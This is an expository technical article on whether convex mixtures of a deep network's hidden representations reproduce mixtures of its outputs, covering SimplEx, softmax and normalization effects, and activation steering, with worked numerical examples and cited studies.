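# Do Mixtures of Hidden Representations Track a Deep Network's Outputs?

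## What it means for mixtures of representations to track outputs

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The list a layer computes for a particular input is that input's *latent representation* at that layer. A list of 50 numbers is also a point in a 50-dimensional space, and points in the same space can be averaged.

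Some explanation methods rebuild a new input's representation as a weighted average of the representations of known examples, then treat the network's output as the same weighted average of those examples' outputs. If an ambiguous handwritten digit's representation lies 70% of the way from that of a known 9 to that of a known 4, its scores should be 70% those of the 4 and 30% those of the 9. Whether this holds depends on the network, the layer, and the exact claim being made.

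Several practices rely on some version of the assumption that mixtures of representations track outputs. SimplEx, which Crabbé, Qian and colleagues introduced in *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), explains a prediction as a blend of familiar cases, such as patients a doctor already knows. The distance from a new input to the nearest such blend can be used to flag unfamiliar inputs. Researchers who edit a network's activations also often move them along a straight line and expect the output to change accordingly.

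### A network as two maps

Pick a layer and cut the network there. The part before the cut is a map *g* that takes an input *x* to its latent representation *h*. The part after the cut, the *readout*, is a map *l* that takes *h* to the output. The whole network *f* is one map after the other:

f = l ∘ g, which means f(x) = l(g(x)).

Our running example is a network that Crabbé and colleagues studied, which classifies images from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The input is a grid of 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Several layers reduce these to the 50 numbers that make up *h*. A final layer turns *h* into 10 raw scores, called *logits*, one for each digit from 0 to 9. The *softmax* function then converts the logits to probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the ten results are positive and add up to one.

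"The output" could therefore mean the logits or the probabilities. Crabbé and colleagues take it to mean the logits, since the logits determine the probabilities. It means the logits here too, unless probabilities are mentioned.

In the digit classifier, the readout *l* is a single linear map plus a constant (an affine map) from 50 numbers to 10, as is usual when the network is cut after the last hidden layer. The network can also be cut earlier, in which case *l* includes all the later layers and their nonlinearities and is a much more complicated function.

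A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector at each token position, called the *residual stream*, to which every layer adds its result. In GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, this vector has 1,600 numbers. For a language model, *g* maps a prompt to the residual stream at some layer and position, and *l* maps that vector to a logit for every token in the vocabulary, with the vectors at the other positions held fixed. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) added a "wedding" vector to the stream at layer 6 to steer the model's continuations toward weddings. On one prompt, adding only the first 1,120 of the vector's 1,600 numbers produced *more* talk of weddings than adding all of them, so an output need not change in proportion to an edit.

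### Mixtures, hulls and residuals

A *convex combination*, or *mixture*, of some points is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one:

w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and w₁ + … + wₙ = 1.

The *convex hull* of the points is the set of all their mixtures. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three points it is normally a filled triangle. The *corpus* is the set of reference examples whose representations go into the mixture.

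Suppose three reference points lie in a plane at A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4). The point (1, 1) is inside their hull because it equals ½A + ¼B + ¼C. The point (3, 3) is outside, since the only weights that sum to one and reproduce it are −½ for A, ¾ for B and ¾ for C, and a mixture cannot have negative weights. The closest mixture is (2, 2), halfway between B and C and about 1.41 away from (3, 3). The distance from a representation to the nearest point of the corpus's hull is called the *corpus residual*. It is zero inside the hull and on its edge.

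The weights need not be unique. If we add a fourth reference point D at (2, 2), that point can be written either as all D or as half B and half C. Crabbé and colleagues show that the weights are always unique if no reference point is a weighted combination of the others, with weights that sum to one but may be negative. In a space of 50 dimensions, at most 51 points can satisfy that condition. Their digit experiments used a corpus of 1,000, so some points in its hull must have several sets of weights, each a valid description of the same representation.

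### Why not average the inputs?

Writing a new image as a pixel-by-pixel mixture of known images would be simpler than mixing their hidden representations, but the weights would no longer carry over to the outputs. For example, the absolute value function maps both −1 and 1 to 1, so the average of the outputs is 1, but the average of the inputs is 0, which the function maps to 0. A deep network contains many such nonlinearities.

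The pixel average of two images can also look unlike anything in the data. Averaging a 3 and a 7, for example, gives two faint digits, one on top of the other. *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer* (2018) gives a clear example using 32 × 32 pictures of single lines. The correct picture halfway between two lines is one line at the intermediate angle, but the pixel average contains two half-strength lines.

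Classifiers handle such blends badly. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, blended pairs of training images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and counted how often a network predicted a class that belonged to neither image. An ordinarily trained network made this mistake more often than one trained on blends. The problem persists even when the blended images share a label. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, took sets of four images to which a classifier gave the same label and checked a grid of direct blends of the four. Across six classifiers trained on ImageNet photographs, the share of sets in which every sampled blend kept that label ranged from only 6.5% to 41.5%, depending on the classifier. The sampled blends cover only a surface within the hull of the four images, so checking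 the whole hull could lower these figures but not raise them.

*Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) makes the most direct comparison of pixels with hidden activity, using a CIFAR-10 classifier with 64 numbers in its last hidden layer. Replacing each test image with the nearest pixel mixture of training images cut the classifier's accuracy from above 90% to 33%, while replacing each test image's *representation* with the nearest mixture of training representations left the accuracy unchanged. In the hidden-layer mixtures, 78% of the training images had the same label as the test image, compared with 27% in the pixel mixtures. Yousefzadeh also found that a straight line between two images became a highly curved path in the hidden layer, so a halfway point in pixels is generally not a halfway point in *h*.

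Averaging in a hidden layer instead dates back at least to *Better Mixing via Deep Representations* (2012). Bengio, Mesnil and colleagues used generative networks, which can turn a hidden vector back into an image, to blend pairs of faces at different depths. One pair showed two overlapping mouths when blended in pixels but only one mouth when blended in the second hidden layer. When the two faces were nearest neighbors, depth made no visible difference. The researchers' explanation was that deeper layers unfold the tangled regions that natural images occupy, so a straight line between two images is more likely to stay among plausible ones.

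Crabbé and colleagues average in latent space for another reason. Only a linear map follows the last hidden layer, and it takes a weighted average of representations to the same weighted average of outputs. This argument is about outputs and would hold even if the mixture corresponded to no plausible image. Bengio and colleagues were arguing about plausibility, and their blends are not direct evidence about a classifier's scores. People often cite both arguments in support of "averaging in latent space", which is one way they conflate distinct claims.

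### Three questions that are easy to confuse

It helps to give the claims separate names.

- *The hull question:* is a given representation inside the hull of the reference representations, or near it?
- *The mixing question:* does the output at a mixture of representations equal the same mixture of the outputs? If so, the readout has the *mixing property*.
- *The reachability question:* is the mixture something that the network would produce from a real input?

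Explaining by examples requires good answers to both the hull and mixing questions, while warning about unfamiliar inputs requires only a good answer to the hull question. Reachability matters a great deal to someone who edits activations to learn how a network normally works.

A toy network shows that each can hold without the others. Its input is an angle θ, represented as the point (cos θ, sin θ), so every real input lands on a circle of radius 1. The corpus consists of the angles 0°, 120° and 240°, and the convex hull of their representations is a triangle inscribed in the circle.

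Suppose first that the readout returns the horizontal coordinate. Then only the mixing property holds. The readout is linear, so applying it to a blend of representations gives exactly the same blend of their outputs. But a new input at 60° lies outside the triangle, half a unit from the nearest edge. No angle produces a genuine blend of the corpus points, because every input lies on the circle, while such blends fall inside it.

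If the readout is instead the squared distance from the center, every real input gives 1. Editing the representation to the exact center keeps it well within the hull, because the center is the equal mixture of the three corpus points. The same mixture of their outputs is 1, but the readout at the center is 0, and no angle produces that representation.

Finally, we can keep that readout but let the input specify a distance from the center as well as an angle, so that real inputs fill the whole disc. The center is now reachable, but the output there is still 0, while mixing requires 1. The input at 60° on the rim is also still outside the triangle.

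The questions are connected when a real input's representation lies *exactly* inside the hull. The mixture that rebuilds the representation is then reachable, because that input produces it, but if the representation is only close to the hull, the mixture that approximates it may not be reachable.

In real networks, too, exact mixing does not guarantee that a mixture can match a test image's representation. In Yousefzadeh's classifier, a linear map follows the last hidden layer, so the logits of a mixture are exactly the same mixture of the logits. Yet every CIFAR-10 test image lay outside the hull of the training images in that layer. Some were only just outside, but others were farther away. For example, a photograph of a bird between parallel wires had a residual of 2.143, while the nearest boundary between two classes was only 0.3745 away.

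Language models normally have mixing without reachability at the last layer. The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are both finite, so there are finitely many prompts and final representations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely give different representations at the last token, and they found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models. But a line segment between two distinct representations contains infinitely many mixtures, so all but finitely many of them are states that no prompt produces, however well behaved the readout is.

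*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) extends this line of argument to edits that add a vector to the residual stream. Almost surely, no prompt reproduces the edited state. Even a vector chosen to force a match at one token position almost surely fails to give a match at the next.

Taken literally, the reachability question nearly always has the answer "no" in language models. That answer is of limited use because experimenters usually want to know whether a mixture resembles the states that real inputs produce, while the theorems concern exact equality. A mixture could be unreachable and still be very close to a reachable state. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to later work.

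Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, tested that looser version for three common ways of editing activations and found that the edited representations often left the natural distribution. This can be harmless, for example when the next step multiplies *h* by a matrix W and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0. Then W(h + v) = Wh, so the result is unchanged. But it can mislead experimenters when the edit activates pathways that ordinary inputs leave inactive and the output still seems to confirm their hypothesis.

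For images, "real input" is hard to define, because an array of pixels may match a mixture of representations well without being a picture that any camera would take. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes a search for images whose representations matched mixtures of two other images' representations. With a standard network, the search started from plain pixel blends and returned pictures that looked much like them.

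Lying inside the hull guarantees very little about the output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations at layer 28 over all the questions with the same answer. They then moved the activation in a straight line from one day's average to another's. Every point on that line is a mixture of the two averages, so it is in their hull. As the activation moved, the probability jumped between non-adjacent days. In their tasks, which also covered months, letters and ages, unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability near the midpoint than any single answer of the right kind.

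Of these two symptoms, only the surge of unrelated tokens is a failure of mixing, at least for probabilities. A half-and-half blend of the "Monday" and "Thursday" outputs should leave most of the probability on those two days. The jump is consistent with mixing, because a network with a perfect mixing property would also move probability straight from Monday to Thursday and skip Tuesday and Wednesday. Wurgaft and colleagues consider the jump unnatural because the unedited model puts most of its probability on one day and spreads the rest over that day's neighbors.

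## Why the last layer preserves mixtures, and what softmax changes

For an ordinary classifier cut at its last hidden layer, a few lines of algebra settle the mixing question for the logits. Write the affine readout with a matrix A and a constant vector b, the bias:

y = Ah + b.

Take reference representations h₁, …, hₙ with outputs y₁, …, yₙ, and average the outputs with weights w₁, …, wₙ:

Σwᵢyᵢ = Σwᵢ(Ahᵢ + b) = A(Σwᵢhᵢ) + (Σwᵢ)b.

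Applying the readout to the mixed representation gives A(Σwᵢhᵢ) + b. Averaging the separate outputs with the same weights gives A(Σwᵢhᵢ) + (Σwᵢ)b. The two agree if the weights sum to one. If the weights summed to 0.9, the averaged outputs would lack a tenth of the bias.

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* drops the bias from its formulas because the earlier layers can absorb it. One way to do this is to append a 1 to every representation and make b an extra column of A. But a mixture of such representations ends in a 1 only if the weights sum to one, so that condition still applies.

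The derivation doesn't require the weights to be non-negative, which is the other half of the definition of a mixture. In the earlier plane example, the point (3, 3) needed weights of −½, ¾ and ¾, and an affine readout at that point still gives exactly that combination of the three outputs. Non-negative weights matter for other reasons, because they define the hull and because an explanation that gives a known patient a weight of −½ is hard to interpret.

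A network with random weights preserves mixtures at its last layer just as exactly as a trained one, so finding that logits mix there doesn't show what a network has learned. Training does affect where the representations lie, and therefore how closely a mixture of known cases can match a new one, which researchers have to measure.

Conversely, a readout that preserves every mixture of every set of points must be affine. If any nonlinear step, such as softmax, comes after the cut, at least some mixtures are not preserved exactly.

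### Mixing logits is not mixing probabilities

In *Supplementary Material*, Crabbé, Qian and colleagues (2021) describe a second network, which predicts deaths from prostate cancer. Like the digit classifier, it ends in a linear layer and a softmax. SimplEx leaves out the softmax in both cases. This loses no information for any single input, but it does not imply that probabilities mix the way logits do.

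In symbols, softmax gives class k the probability pₖ = exp(yₖ)/Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials, so yₖ = log pₖ + log Z. Now mix the logits of two inputs, with probabilities p and q, using weights w and 1 − w. Exponentiating the mixed logit for class k gives pₖʷqₖ¹⁻ʷ, times a factor that is the same for every class and therefore cancels when softmax rescales:

rₖ = pₖʷqₖ¹⁻ʷ / Σⱼ pⱼʷqⱼ¹⁻ʷ.

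This is the *normalized geometric mean* of the two distributions. The ordinary, arithmetic mean would be wpₖ + (1 − w)qₖ.

Suppose a three-class network gives one input the logits (4, 0, 0) and another the logits (0, 4, 0). Softmax converts these to probabilities of about (0.965, 0.018, 0.018) and (0.018, 0.965, 0.018).

| Half-and-half mixture of | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
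| the logits, giving (2, 2, 0) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| the probabilities | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

The probability of class 3 more than triples, although it is low for both inputs. The geometric mean of 0.965 and 0.018 is only 0.13, far below their arithmetic mean of 0.49, but class 3 has probability 0.018 in both distributions, so either mean leaves it at 0.018. Rescaling the three geometric means to sum to one raises class 3 to 0.06. Some of the surge of unrelated tokens that Wurgaft and colleagues saw near the midpoint between two days of the week could therefore arise even if the logits mixed perfectly.

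The third class can also become the predicted class. With logits (4, 0, 3) and (0, 4, 3), it is the runner-up for both inputs, at 27%. Averaging the probabilities keeps it at 27%, behind two classes at 37%. Mixing the logits gives (2, 2, 3), which puts it first with 58%. The network therefore predicts a class at the midpoint that it predicted for neither input, even though the mixing property holds exactly for the logits.

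When only two classes are plausible, softmax exaggerates the larger weight. In the earlier example, the ambiguous digit's representation is 70% that of a known 4 and 30% that of a known 9. If the network is 99% sure of each known digit and we ignore the other eight classes, the mixed logits give a 4 a probability of 86%, not 70%. SimplEx's weights are therefore shares of the logits, and hence of the log-odds between any two classes, rather than shares of the predicted probability.

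The identity appears in earlier work on dropout, a training method that randomly switches off units and so in effect trains a huge family of overlapping networks. *An empirical analysis of dropout in piecewise linear networks* (2013) explains that if a model is a single softmax layer with weights W and bias b, the normalized geometric mean of the family's predictions is exactly the prediction of one network with weights W/2 and bias b. The weights are halved because each input unit is on half the time, which halves its average contribution to the logits, while the bias is always on. In networks with nonlinear hidden layers, halving the weights only approximates the geometric mean.

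Neither mean is the correct choice in general. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (2026), which combines the predictions of ten separately trained networks, treats both as members of one family of power means. But someone who mixes last-layer representations cannot choose between them, because the result is always the geometric mean.

### Two bell curves

The difference can be much larger when there are many possible outputs. Suppose a network predicts a number, and its prediction for one input is a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, while for another input the mean is 700 and the deviation is again 100. Up to constants, the logits are the log densities

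−(x − 300)²/(2 · 100²) and −(x − 700)²/(2 · 100²).

Their average is −(x − 500)²/(2 · 100²) − 2. The constant −2 cancels in the rescaling, so the mixed prediction is a normal distribution with mean 500 and deviation 100. Averaging the probabilities also gives a mean of 500, but the variance is 50,000, a deviation of about 224. Of that variance, 100² comes from the spread within each curve and 200² from the distance between each curve's mean and 500. The averaged curve has two humps, at 300 and 700, and at 500 it is only about a quarter as high as at the humps.

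The geometric mean thus puts most of its probability on numbers that were rather unlikely under both original predictions. Its single moving hump suits someone who wants to slide a prediction smoothly from 300 to 700, but expressing "either about 300 or about 700, I don't know which" requires the two humps. These numbers come from *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), where straight-line edits to a real language model's last layer produced a large spread at 500 rather than the 100 of the ideal calculation.

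### Averages that one softmax cannot produce

In a language model, there is usually no hidden vector, at the midpoint or elsewhere, that yields the averaged probabilities.

*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) gives the words *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* as a simple case. The readout has a vector for each word, and a word's logit is the product of that vector with the hidden state. Suppose the four vectors form an exact parallelogram, so that king + woman = queen + man. The logits then satisfy the same equation for every hidden state, and after exponentiating,

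p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man).

If *king* and *woman* are equally likely, this equation allows each at most 25%, so no hidden state can split all the probability evenly between them. In the most symmetrical case, one state predicts *king* with near certainty, its mirror image predicts *woman* with near certainty, and an equal mixture of the two states gives all four words exactly 25%. Averaging the two states' probabilities would instead give *king* and *woman* about 50% each.

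In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), Yang, Dai and colleagues described the general limit. If the hidden state has d numbers, the log-probabilities from a single softmax can vary in at most d independent directions, apart from a shift common to all tokens. A vocabulary has far more than d tokens. They compared two designs that each compute several hidden vectors per context. One averages the vectors before the softmax, which is the same as averaging logits and leaves a single softmax of a single vector, so the limit remains. The other applies softmax to each vector and averages the probabilities, which removes the limit because the logarithm of a sum is not linear.

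The second design lowered a strong model's test perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 57.3 to 54.4 on the Penn Treebank benchmark, with slightly fewer parameters. This improvement fits the idea that real text sometimes requires "either this or that" predictions that averaged logits cannot express. But it does not prove that the limit caused the higher perplexity, and the models were small recurrent networks.

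### Two coordinate systems for one softmax

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, put the two kinds of mixing into one framework. Write λ for the hidden vector that the readout multiplies, and γ for the vectors it holds for the tokens, so that token y has logit λ · γ(y). The same prediction then has two sets of coordinates:

- the *primal* coordinates are λ itself;
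- the *dual* coordinates φ are the average of all the tokens' vectors, weighted by the probabilities that λ gives them.

Moving along a straight line in λ mixes logits. A line that is straight in λ is generally curved in φ, and vice versa. Averaging two sets of probabilities also averages their φ, so lines that are straight in φ, called dual lines, are the natural counterpart of mixing probabilities.

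Park and colleagues characterize both lines using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on their order. A point on the primal line minimizes the weighted sum of divergences *from* the new distribution *to* the two originals. That sum becomes very large if the new distribution gives much probability to something that is very unlikely under at least one original, so the result resembles a logical AND. A point on the dual line minimizes the weighted sum of divergences in the other direction, which heavily penalizes giving too little probability to anything likely under at least one original. The result therefore resembles an OR.

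The pattern appeared in both models tested. In MetaCLIP-2, which matches captions with images, the primal midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" gave a picture of a black-and-white dog a much higher probability than either caption alone did. In a language model, the primal midpoint between a context that predicted "Paris" and one that predicted "Berlin" suppressed both cities and promoted words that suited either context, such as "the" and "called". Dual midpoints kept both sets of answers. The AND label fits some primal mixtures poorly, though. In the parallelogram example, *queen* and *man* gain probability without being likely in either original.

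The paper calls the dual line a linear mixture of the two distributions. For the digit classifier, with 50 hidden numbers and ten classes, this is exact as long as the ten class vectors are not degenerate. For a language model it is normally an approximation, because of the limit that Yang and colleagues described. The dual point is then the softmax distribution closest to the averaged probabilities, as measured by the same KL divergence. Statisticians call this moment averaging, and *The Fisher Geometry and Geodesics of the Multivariate Normals, without Differential Geometry* (2023) notes that it adds variance for normal distributions. In the example with means 300 and 700, it gives a single broad hump with mean 500 and standard deviation 224, which matches the mean and spread of the averaged probabilities but not their two humps.

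Park and colleagues then applied the framework to steering, which means pushing a representation toward some concept. They start from a *linear probe*, a direction β whose product with λ indicates how strongly the concept is present. The usual method adds a multiple of β to λ, while their *dual steering* adds it to φ. They prove that, of all the states with a given probe reading, dual steering finds the one whose predictions diverge least from the original ones. If the concept also separates cleanly from everything else in the output, the same state changes the rest of the output least. For example, turning "father" into "mother" should not change the probability of "friend".

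In practice the method takes many small steps in λ, because φ cannot leave the convex hull of the token vectors and a direct step could overshoot. Each step solves a system of equations involving the covariance of the token vectors under the current probabilities. When nearly all the probability is on a few tokens, that system may have no solution, so the researchers first apply a small correction that spreads the probability out.

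They tested this on Gemma-3-4B, with concepts such as changing a verb to its third-person form or an English word to a French one, and on MetaCLIP-2, with concepts such as changing a cat to a dog. In either coordinate system, the difference between average representations worked as a probe, separating held-out examples with the concept from those without it. Both steering methods also brought the target concept's probability close to 1, but ordinary steering raised the probability of third options along the way, as in the three-class example. After the words "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", ordinary steering moved much of the probability to the unrelated token "to", while dual steering moved it directly from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When the researchers steered from cat to dog, the ordinary method at one stage ranked a picture containing both animals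 first.

Dual steering did better on all three of the paper's measures of side effects, but the margin depended on the probe. When the probe β was the difference between average λ vectors, ordinary steering often preserved the off-target probabilities well too, although their ranking could still shift. The theorem also assumes that the probe is accurate everywhere, but at the same probe reading, dual-steered states typically showed the concept less strongly than states from real contexts. All the experiments were at the softmax layer, whereas people usually steer at earlier layers.

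### The normalization step in transformers

In a transformer, even the logits of a mixture of last-layer representations need not equal the same mixture of their logits. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) point out in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* that virtually all widely used language models have a normalization step between the final residual stream and the matrix that produces the logits. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common versions, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, with a tiny constant added to avoid dividing by zero. The output has length √d, where d is the number of entries, whatever the length of the input. The normalized vectors therefore lie on a sphere, and the logits lie on an ellipsoid, or stretched sphere. Some models add another nonlinearity after this. For example, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) mention in *Whose Effect Is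 It?* that Gemma-2 caps its final logits.

It now matters where the mixing takes place, because the rest of the readout after the normalization is affine (unless there is a cap) and so preserves mixtures exactly. But a mixture of two different points on a sphere lies inside the sphere, while the network's own normalized vectors lie on it, apart from the slight effect of the tiny constant. Park and colleagues' λ is a vector from after the normalization, since it multiplies the token vectors directly.

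If vectors are mixed before the normalization, where researchers usually edit the residual stream, the logits no longer mix exactly. Take two vectors of equal length r at an angle θ. Their midpoint has length r·cos(θ/2), which is shorter than r, and the normalization scales it up to the same length as the two normalized vectors. If no bias follows, the midpoint's logits equal the average of the two vectors' logits multiplied by 1/cos(θ/2). That factor is 1.15 at 60°, 1.41 at 90° and 2 at 120°.

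The stretch leaves the ranking of the tokens unchanged but makes the prediction more confident. In the three-class example, suppose the hidden vectors are (4, 0, 0) and (0, 4, 0), which are orthogonal, and the normalization keeps every vector at length 4. The midpoint (2, 2, 0) becomes (2.83, 2.83, 0), and the probabilities are about (0.49, 0.49, 0.03). The stretch roughly halves the third class's probability, and the result happens to be closer to the averaged probabilities than exact logit mixing was. For the two bell curves, a factor of 1.41 would narrow the mixed curve from a standard deviation of 100 to 84, so this stretch cannot by itself explain the large spread that Sarfati and colleagues measured.

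Unequal lengths are worse for explanation by examples because they change the weights. If one vector is three times as long as the other, a half-and-half mixture produces logits with weights of 75% for the longer vector and 25% for the shorter one, multiplied by a stretch factor.

Such differences in length can have a function. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the final layer that write to directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Their output still lengthens the vector, so the normalization shrinks all the other components and the prediction becomes less confident. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) confirmed the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. Fixing any of three such neurons at its average value worsened the original model's predictions but made no difference in a version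 with the normalization removed.

A common workaround is to freeze the scale. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), for example, divides by the scale computed for the unedited input even after an edit, which makes the readout linear again. A mixture of two prompts has two such scales, one for each prompt, and neither is what the network would compute for the mixture.

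Baroni and colleagues measured how much error freezing the normalization scale can introduce in a related task. In GPT-2 Small, they estimated each attention head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit, once with the scale frozen and once by removing the head's output and recomputing the scale. The two estimates differed by 49% of the average effect size. This error comes from removing components rather than mixing prompts, but the same division causes both kinds of error. The discrepancy was zero in the versions without normalization, because their readout is affine and mixes logits exactly. They made these versions by fine-tuning the models while removing the normalization one piece at a time. This raised GPT-2 XL's prediction loss by only about 0.03, but it left all the models markedly overconfident.

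## Rebuilding a new input from reference examples

An affine readout preserves mixtures, so the remaining question at the last layer is how closely a mixture of known examples can match a new one. SimplEx searches for the closest such mixture and presents its weights as an explanation.

### Finding the closest mixture

The user first picks the corpus, which can differ from the network's training data. The search ignores the examples' true labels. The network computes a latent representation for every corpus example and for the new input.

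SimplEx then looks for the point ĥ of the corpus's hull that lies nearest to the new representation h. In other words, it minimizes

‖h − (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ)‖²

over all non-negative weights that sum to one. Plain gradient descent would violate those two conditions. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* therefore gives each corpus example an unrestricted number, or pre-weight, and applies softmax to the pre-weights to get the weights. All pre-weights start at zero, so the search begins at the plain average of the corpus. Each step computes the squared distance and shifts the pre-weights in the direction that reduces it. At the end, SimplEx returns the weights and the remaining distance, which is the corpus residual.

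In the earlier example in the plane, the references are A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (0, 4), and the target is (3, 3). The search starts at the average of the references, (1.33, 1.33). Moving weight from A to B or C brings the mixture closer to the target, so A's weight shrinks toward zero, B and C split the rest equally, and the mixture approaches (2, 2). A's weight never quite reaches zero, because softmax always returns positive numbers.

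With 1,000 references, the mixture would have many tiny weights and be tedious to read. The user can therefore limit it to K examples. SimplEx does this by penalizing all but the K largest weights, which pushes those smaller weights toward zero.

### Reading the weights

A weight near one means that a single reference nearly reproduces the new representation by itself, and a weight near zero means that the reference hardly matters. Crabbé and colleagues showed ten clinicians an example in which a network predicted that a patient named Joe would die of prostate cancer. SimplEx had rebuilt Joe's representation as 66% Bill, who died of the disease, and 34% Max, who survived. (The 66% is a share of the logits, not a 66% chance of death.)

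Six of the ten agreed that the values of the weights were important, and five agreed that replacing them with equal weights would lose valuable information. Six agreed that they would have had doubts about the prediction for Joe if Bill had not died of the cancer. Four agreed that clinicians need to choose the corpus themselves, and five disagreed. These are all opinions about one example, and the study didn't test whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions.

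The choice of corpus can change the conclusion. In one case, a network trained on American patients made a wrong prediction for a British patient. A corpus of 1,000 American patients produced a reassuring explanation, made up of very similar patients whom the network had classified correctly. With a corpus of 1,000 British patients, the most relevant match was a patient the network had misclassified.

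The weights alone don't show which of Bill's features make him resemble Joe. SimplEx identifies these features with the *integrated Jacobian*. It starts from a baseline input, such as an all-black image or a patient with average features, and moves in a straight line through input space to a reference example, adding up how each feature's change shifts the latent representation. This gives one latent vector per feature. The feature's score is the component of that vector along the line from the baseline's representation to the new input's, and the weighted scores of all features and references sum to one if the mixture is exact. In a test with 500 reference digits, Crabbé and colleagues blacked out the highest-scoring pixels of every reference and measured how much the residuals of 100 test digits grew. The residuals grew more than when they chose the pixels by Integrated Gradients, a standard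 method that traces changes in the output instead, but the advantage disappeared once they blacked out many pixels. Nine of the ten clinicians considered such feature-level information important.

### How close the mixtures came

Crabbé and colleagues measured the precision of these mixtures on two networks, each with 50 numbers in its last hidden layer. They trained the first, the prostate-cancer network, on 35,700 patients from an American registry, and it was right for 85–86% of test patients. Its corpus had 100 patients. The second, the digit classifier, had a corpus of 1,000 images. For each, they drew the corpus at random from the training set and repeated the experiment ten times, with a newly trained network and a new corpus each time.

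They scored the results with R², which compares the squared errors with the variation among the test examples. A score of 1 means a perfect match. A score of 0 means the results are no better than using the test set's average for every example, and a negative score means they are worse. They computed R² separately for the representations and the logits.

SimplEx scored close to 1 on both measures for both networks. The scores rose with K and leveled off at about K = 5.

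The main competitors were two nearest-neighbor methods. One averages the K corpus representations closest to the new one, and the other weights them in inverse proportion to their distance. Both did best at a small K and got steadily worse as K grew, because they had to give weight to neighbors that had little to do with the input, while SimplEx can give such examples almost no weight. SimplEx's scores also varied less from run to run, especially with the small cancer corpus. A third experiment, on a network that forecasts artificial time series from 100 latent numbers, ranked the methods in the same order.

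### What the scores measure

Some of these results were almost inevitable. A nearest-neighbor average is a mixture of corpus representations, so it lies in the hull. SimplEx searches the whole hull for the closest point, so no nearest-neighbor average can get closer in latent space unless the search stops before finding that point. The experiment still shows that the search works in practice and that the choice of weights makes a noticeable difference.

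The output scores add little independent evidence either. Because the readout is linear, a latent error of h − ĥ produces an output error of A(h − ĥ), which is at most the size of the latent error times a constant that depends on the readout. The experiment's only finding about these networks is that new representations lay close to the hull of a modest random sample of the training data.

The output scores were mostly higher than the latent ones because the readout discards many latent errors. The digit classifier's readout turns 50 numbers into 10, so errors along at least 40 independent directions in latent space have no effect on the logits.

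Suppose a latent representation has two numbers and the readout uses only the first. Across the test inputs, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. The mixtures have a mean squared error of 0.04 on the first number and 0.46 on the second.

- The latent R² is 1 − 0.50/5 = 0.90.
- The output R² is 1 − 0.04/4 = 0.99.

If the readout used only the second number, the output R² would be 0.54, so linearity doesn't guarantee that outputs will score higher. They probably do tend to score higher in trained classifiers, because training rewards a network for spreading inputs out along the directions its readout uses.

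An R² near 1 also doesn't necessarily mean that the reconstruction captures differences between images of the same digit. If the representations of the ten digits form ten tight clusters, most of the variation is between clusters. If that share is 95%, replacing every image's representation with the average for its digit would score 0.95, even though it captures nothing that distinguishes one handwritten 4 from another. Those distinctions are much of the reason for explaining a prediction with particular examples. Crabbé and colleagues report R² for all classes together, which can't separate accuracy between digits from accuracy within each digit.

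The leveling off at K = 5 is more informative. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set of points in 50 dimensions is a mixture of at most 51 of them. Here five were nearly enough, which suggests that the representations form clusters or vary mainly in a few directions, at least in these small networks.

### The representer theorem

*Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* also compares SimplEx with the *representer theorem*, which writes an output as a weighted sum over training examples. Here the weights come from the training process and not from a search. The theorem applies to networks whose training loss includes λ times the squared size of the network's weights, a penalty that discourages large weights. It gives the logits of a new input as

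y = (1 / 2λN) · Σᵢ (zᵢ − pᵢ)(hᵢ · h),

where N is the number of training examples, zᵢ is the true label of example i (written as a 1 for the right class and 0 for the others), and pᵢ is the network's predicted probabilities for it. An example counts for more if the network's prediction for it was poor and if its representation has a large product with the new one. These weights can be negative and needn't sum to one. They rebuild only the output, so there is no latent score to compare.

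Crabbé and colleagues summed over the corpus instead of the full training set, and the results were far worse than giving every input the average output:

| Network | λ | 1/(2λ) | Output R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 0.00001 | 50,000 | −66 million ± 61 million |
| Digits | 0.1 | 5 | −7.2 ± 6.6 |

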